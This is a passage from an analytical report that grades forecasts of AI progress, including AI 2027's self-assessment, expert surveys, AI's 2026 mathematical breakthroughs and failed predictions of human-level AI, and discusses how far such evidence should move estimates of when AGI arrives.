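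Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. At low scores, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees the first rise and expects two more points each time will soon make forecasts that are far too low.

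His personal record is too small to prove much. Of his five formal forecasts, three fell within his stated range and two predicted much slower progress than occurred. If errors in either direction were equally likely, both misses would be too slow a quarter of the time.

Another group's forecasts for FrontierMath were much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored the forecasts of 421 people who had answered a survey about the year ahead. Their median FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. They were also close on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems, but underestimated progress on cybersecurity tasks by 20 percentage points and overestimated progress on fixing real software faults by seven points.

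These forecasters were mostly people early in their careers who already expected rapid progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. But those who expected this by 2030 predicted the benchmarks no better than those who expected it later. Ege Erdil, for example, expects test scores to rise quickly but still thinks AGI is far away, because he doubts that the tests measure progress towards it. Accurate benchmark forecasts are therefore weak evidence for an early AGI date.

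### How the authors of *AI 2027* graded their scenario

In February 2026, two authors of *AI 2027* checked its predictions for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated a "pace of progress" for each measurable prediction. A pace of 1 means progress matched the scenario, and 0.5 means it was half as fast. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

pace = actual change / change predicted for the same period

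For example, in the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model actually reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 percentage points instead of 13. Assuming linear progress, that is about 19% of the predicted pace.

Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, but the figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged first within categories, such as revenue or computing power, and then across them, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule.

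Suppose, for example, that all seven computing predictions have a pace of 0.9 and the other eight, in four categories of two, have a pace of 0.6. The average of the 15 predictions is 0.74, but the average of the five categories is 0.66. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category because they care more about what AI can do than about how many chips companies buy. That choice is sensible, though someone who wanted to show that the scenario was accurate could defend averaging the individual predictions.

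The result also depends on which forecast curve is used. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the group's originally published graph, which contained an error.

The most disputed grade was for uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI software research. The blog Second Thoughts argued that uplift was the most important part of the scenario and had scored only 17%. Kokotajlo replied that the group had since lowered its estimate of uplift at the scenario's starting point. Suppose the scenario had uplift rising from 1.3 to 1.5, while in reality it rose from 1.1 to 1.3. Both gains would be 0.2, but measuring the real one from the scenario's starting value of 1.3 would show no progress.

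The group updated the overall figure to about 75% in July. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they used and how they averaged them. Part of the change may come from which predictions they counted, since they had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, and SWE-bench Verified scores had fallen well short of the forecast. Their largest error was in predicting how many Americans would name AI or technology as the country's most important problem. They also judged the account of mid-2026 "more of a miss", partly because China had apparently not merged its AI projects under state control.

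In the scenario, AI fully automates coding at about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year, after 33 months. At 65% of that pace, the two milestones would take 32 and 51 months, moving them to December 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, they would come in August 2027 and at the end of 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved the 65% dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected slower growth in computing power and staff.

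Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that by November AI was speeding up AI progress as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. Time horizons, however, were well behind the scenario. According to a discussion on the AI Futures Project's site, a central trajectory for the scenario reaches an 80% horizon of about three work weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. A ten-hour horizon is a twelfth of that, which puts AI about 14 months behind if horizons double every four months.

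*AI 2027* has therefore been a good guide to the general direction of events, and a better one than most forecasts of the time. But all the graded predictions concern the period before the most unusual development it predicts. One reader of Second Thoughts described the scenario as two stories: progress continues fairly normally until early 2027, then AI suddenly takes over most office work. Getting the first part nearly right is only weak evidence that the second will happen. The grade is a reason to take the scenario's early dates seriously, but it does not establish a margin of error for the projection of superintelligence by the end of 2028.

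### A mathematics forecast that missed by 28 years

The largest error in the record concerns mathematics. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Todd reports that the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the organisers invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them.

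It took 21 months. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* lists the first signs: in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in discrete geometry, and in July Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to Navier–Stokes, a Millennium Prize problem. Thousands of agents had worked on the problem in parallel, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*.

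OpenAI's large release of solutions in October astonished many mathematicians. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one result, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction".

People who followed AI closely were also wrong. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027. The expert panel's median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

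If the chance was the same every year, a median of 2054 implied about a 4% chance within 21 months. Events with a 4% chance sometimes happen, so this one result doesn't show that the researchers' whole method was bad. But there are other signs that the survey's answers were loosely considered. The median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, 12 years before the date for solving a great mathematical problem. The median date for automating every occupation was 2098.

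The researchers' forecasts have also moved earlier with each survey. Their median for machines better at every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest one. Forecasters who use all the available evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way they will change their minds next. If respondents to the next survey take the events of 2026 into account, their median will very probably be earlier again, so it makes sense to give less weight to the 2042 date now. Portfolio adds that the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less.

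Researchers have predicted some individual abilities too late and others too early. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the forecasts of 352 experts on 32 milestones in the 2016 survey and judged them "just right" overall. When the article was written, AI had begun writing school essays but still couldn't fold laundry or master the video game Angry Birds. Progress in language tended to come sooner than the experts had expected, and progress in games and robotics later. These errors can cancel out in an average over 32 milestones, but they matter much more for forecasting AGI, which requires every necessary ability, including the last to arrive.

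### Predictions of human-level AI that failed

People have confidently predicted human-level AI since the field began. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records more recent claims. The table adds Simon's prediction and Musk's later one.

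| Forecaster | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 | Failed |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Deep learning does better than radiologists | 2021 | Graded as failed, because the number of radiologists grew |
| Elon Musk | AI smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Failed |
| Sam Altman | AI agents join the workforce | 2025 | Graded as failed |
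| Dario Amodei | AI writes 90% of code | 2025 | Graded as failed |
| Elon Musk | AGI | End of 2026 | Not met by early December |

Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. This shows that his career advice was bad, but not whether software could read scans better than radiologists by 2021, which is what he predicted.

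Other verdicts also depend on definitions. AI Forecast Ledger counts Altman's prediction about agents as a failure, but Lifland and Kokotajlo judged a similar prediction in *AI 2027* fairly accurate. That prediction was that AIs would "function more like employees" in 2025. By September 2025 Claude Code was bringing in more than $500 million a year, though agents for everyday errands had few users. Amodei's prediction failed for the industry as a whole, but Observer reports that in January 2026 the head of Claude Code said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code.

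Amodei's claim fits Todd's rule that what leaders promise takes up to three times as long as they say. If the rule also holds for Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027, which the company still held in September 2025, such AI would arrive between early 2027 and about the end of 2029. But Todd based the rule on short-term claims, mostly about products and programming. It doesn't hold for every claim about human-level AI, since Simon's prediction has already taken more than three times as long as he allowed.

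Only five of the 11 forecasts in AI Forecast Ledger had come due by September 2026, and one came true. The correct forecast was Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet with Paul Christiano, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Even if these five were a random sample, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 72%. They are not random, because the site chooses the most prominent predictions, and predictions of little change rarely become prominent.

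### Test scores, revenue and jobs

The next table compares forecasts of different kinds of progress.

| Measure | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, Epoch AI's survey | 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% | Almost none |
| FrontierMath, Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September | Too slow |
| Cybersecurity tasks, survey | 62% by end of 2025 | 82% | Too slow |
| SWE-bench Verified, survey | 88% by end of 2025 | 80.9% | Too fast |
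| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, survey | $16 billion by end of 2025 | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Largest AI company's revenue, *AI 2027* | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion | Too slow |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, most panel forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% | Too slow |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem, survey | 2% by end of 2025 | 0.6% | Too fast |

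Forecasters have underestimated AI revenue more consistently than test scores. Epoch AI found that many respondents had expected revenue to grow two- to threefold in 2025, but it grew almost fivefold. The share of work done with AI's help also rose faster than expected. It is therefore only partly true that forecasters have underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated economic effects.

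Earlier evidence fits the simple pattern better. According to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes underestimated progress on benchmarks. They overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

Revenue also doesn't measure automation, because a firm can pay for AI that makes its staff faster without dismissing anyone. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and he finds they were right. The people who were wrong about automation were mainly those, such as Hinton, who predicted early dates for replacing whole professions.

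Second Thoughts describes AI revenue as extremely high for such a young technology but low for systems as capable as benchmarks imply. It attributes the shortfall to AI's uneven abilities and the difficulty of fitting AI into businesses. Lifland thinks anecdotes about that difficulty should count for little against such rapid revenue growth. Both views are partly right. High revenue shows that AI is useful in real work, which counts against the view that benchmarks measure nothing of value. But it doesn't show that AI can do a whole job, because a company can earn billions from a tool that does a fifth of many people's work.

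### How far the record should move a forecast of AGI

A result should change a forecast only if it was more likely on one view of the future than on another. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, or odds of 1 to 4. A new result that was twice as likely if AGI will arrive by then as if it won't would raise the odds to 2 to 4, a 33% chance. If the result was equally likely either way, the chance stays at 20%.

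The mathematical breakthroughs probably justify multiplying the odds by between 1.5 and 2, which would raise the 20% to between 27% and 33%. They show that AI can solve problems far beyond its training examples, decades before most researchers expected. The factor shouldn't be much larger, because many sceptics already thought AI would do best where a computer can check the answer. The grade for *AI 2027* perhaps justifies a factor of only 1.2, raising 20% to 23%, because much slower forecasts could also have fitted the events of 2025. These factors are judgements, and they overlap, so multiplying them together would count some progress twice.

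The failed predictions deserve some weight too. If one knew only that AGI had not arrived in the 61 years since Simon's forecast, a standard rule for events that have never happened would give about a 5% chance in the next three years:

3 / (61 + 1 + 3) ≈ 4.6%

This is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else about AI, but it treats 1975 and 2026 as equally promising years for reaching AGI. Musk's missed deadlines add almost nothing to it, because few careful forecasters expected him to be right.

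Detailed models have a mixed record as well. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's review of an older model by Ajeya Cotra, which based AGI dates on the computing power of the brain. She was close on spending and chip prices but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when they improved by about 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to a 3.7-fold and a 243-fold gain. The AI Futures Model could be similarly wrong about research taste or uplift, which could make its forecasts too early or too late.

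Even honest forecasters may grade their own predictions generously. Lifland and Kokotajlo reduced this problem by publishing a spreadsheet of every measurable prediction and its result. The State of AI Report, an annual review, also grades itself in public and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025. This 48% hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how likely each event seemed beforehand. A forecaster can score 100% by predicting only events that are almost certain, while one whose predictions come true half the time has done extremely well if each event had a one-in-ten chance.

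A better test would ask people who expect AGI early and people who expect it late to give probabilities for events on which they disagree. Second Thoughts argued that the two camps' predictions hardly differ until very capable AI exists. Lifland expects evidence before then, though he thinks it will need careful interpretation. Useful questions would include whether an AI company can keep up its pace after moving most of its researchers to other work, and whether an AI assistant does better in its second year in a job than in its first. Forecasters have so far answered many more questions about benchmarks than about either of these.
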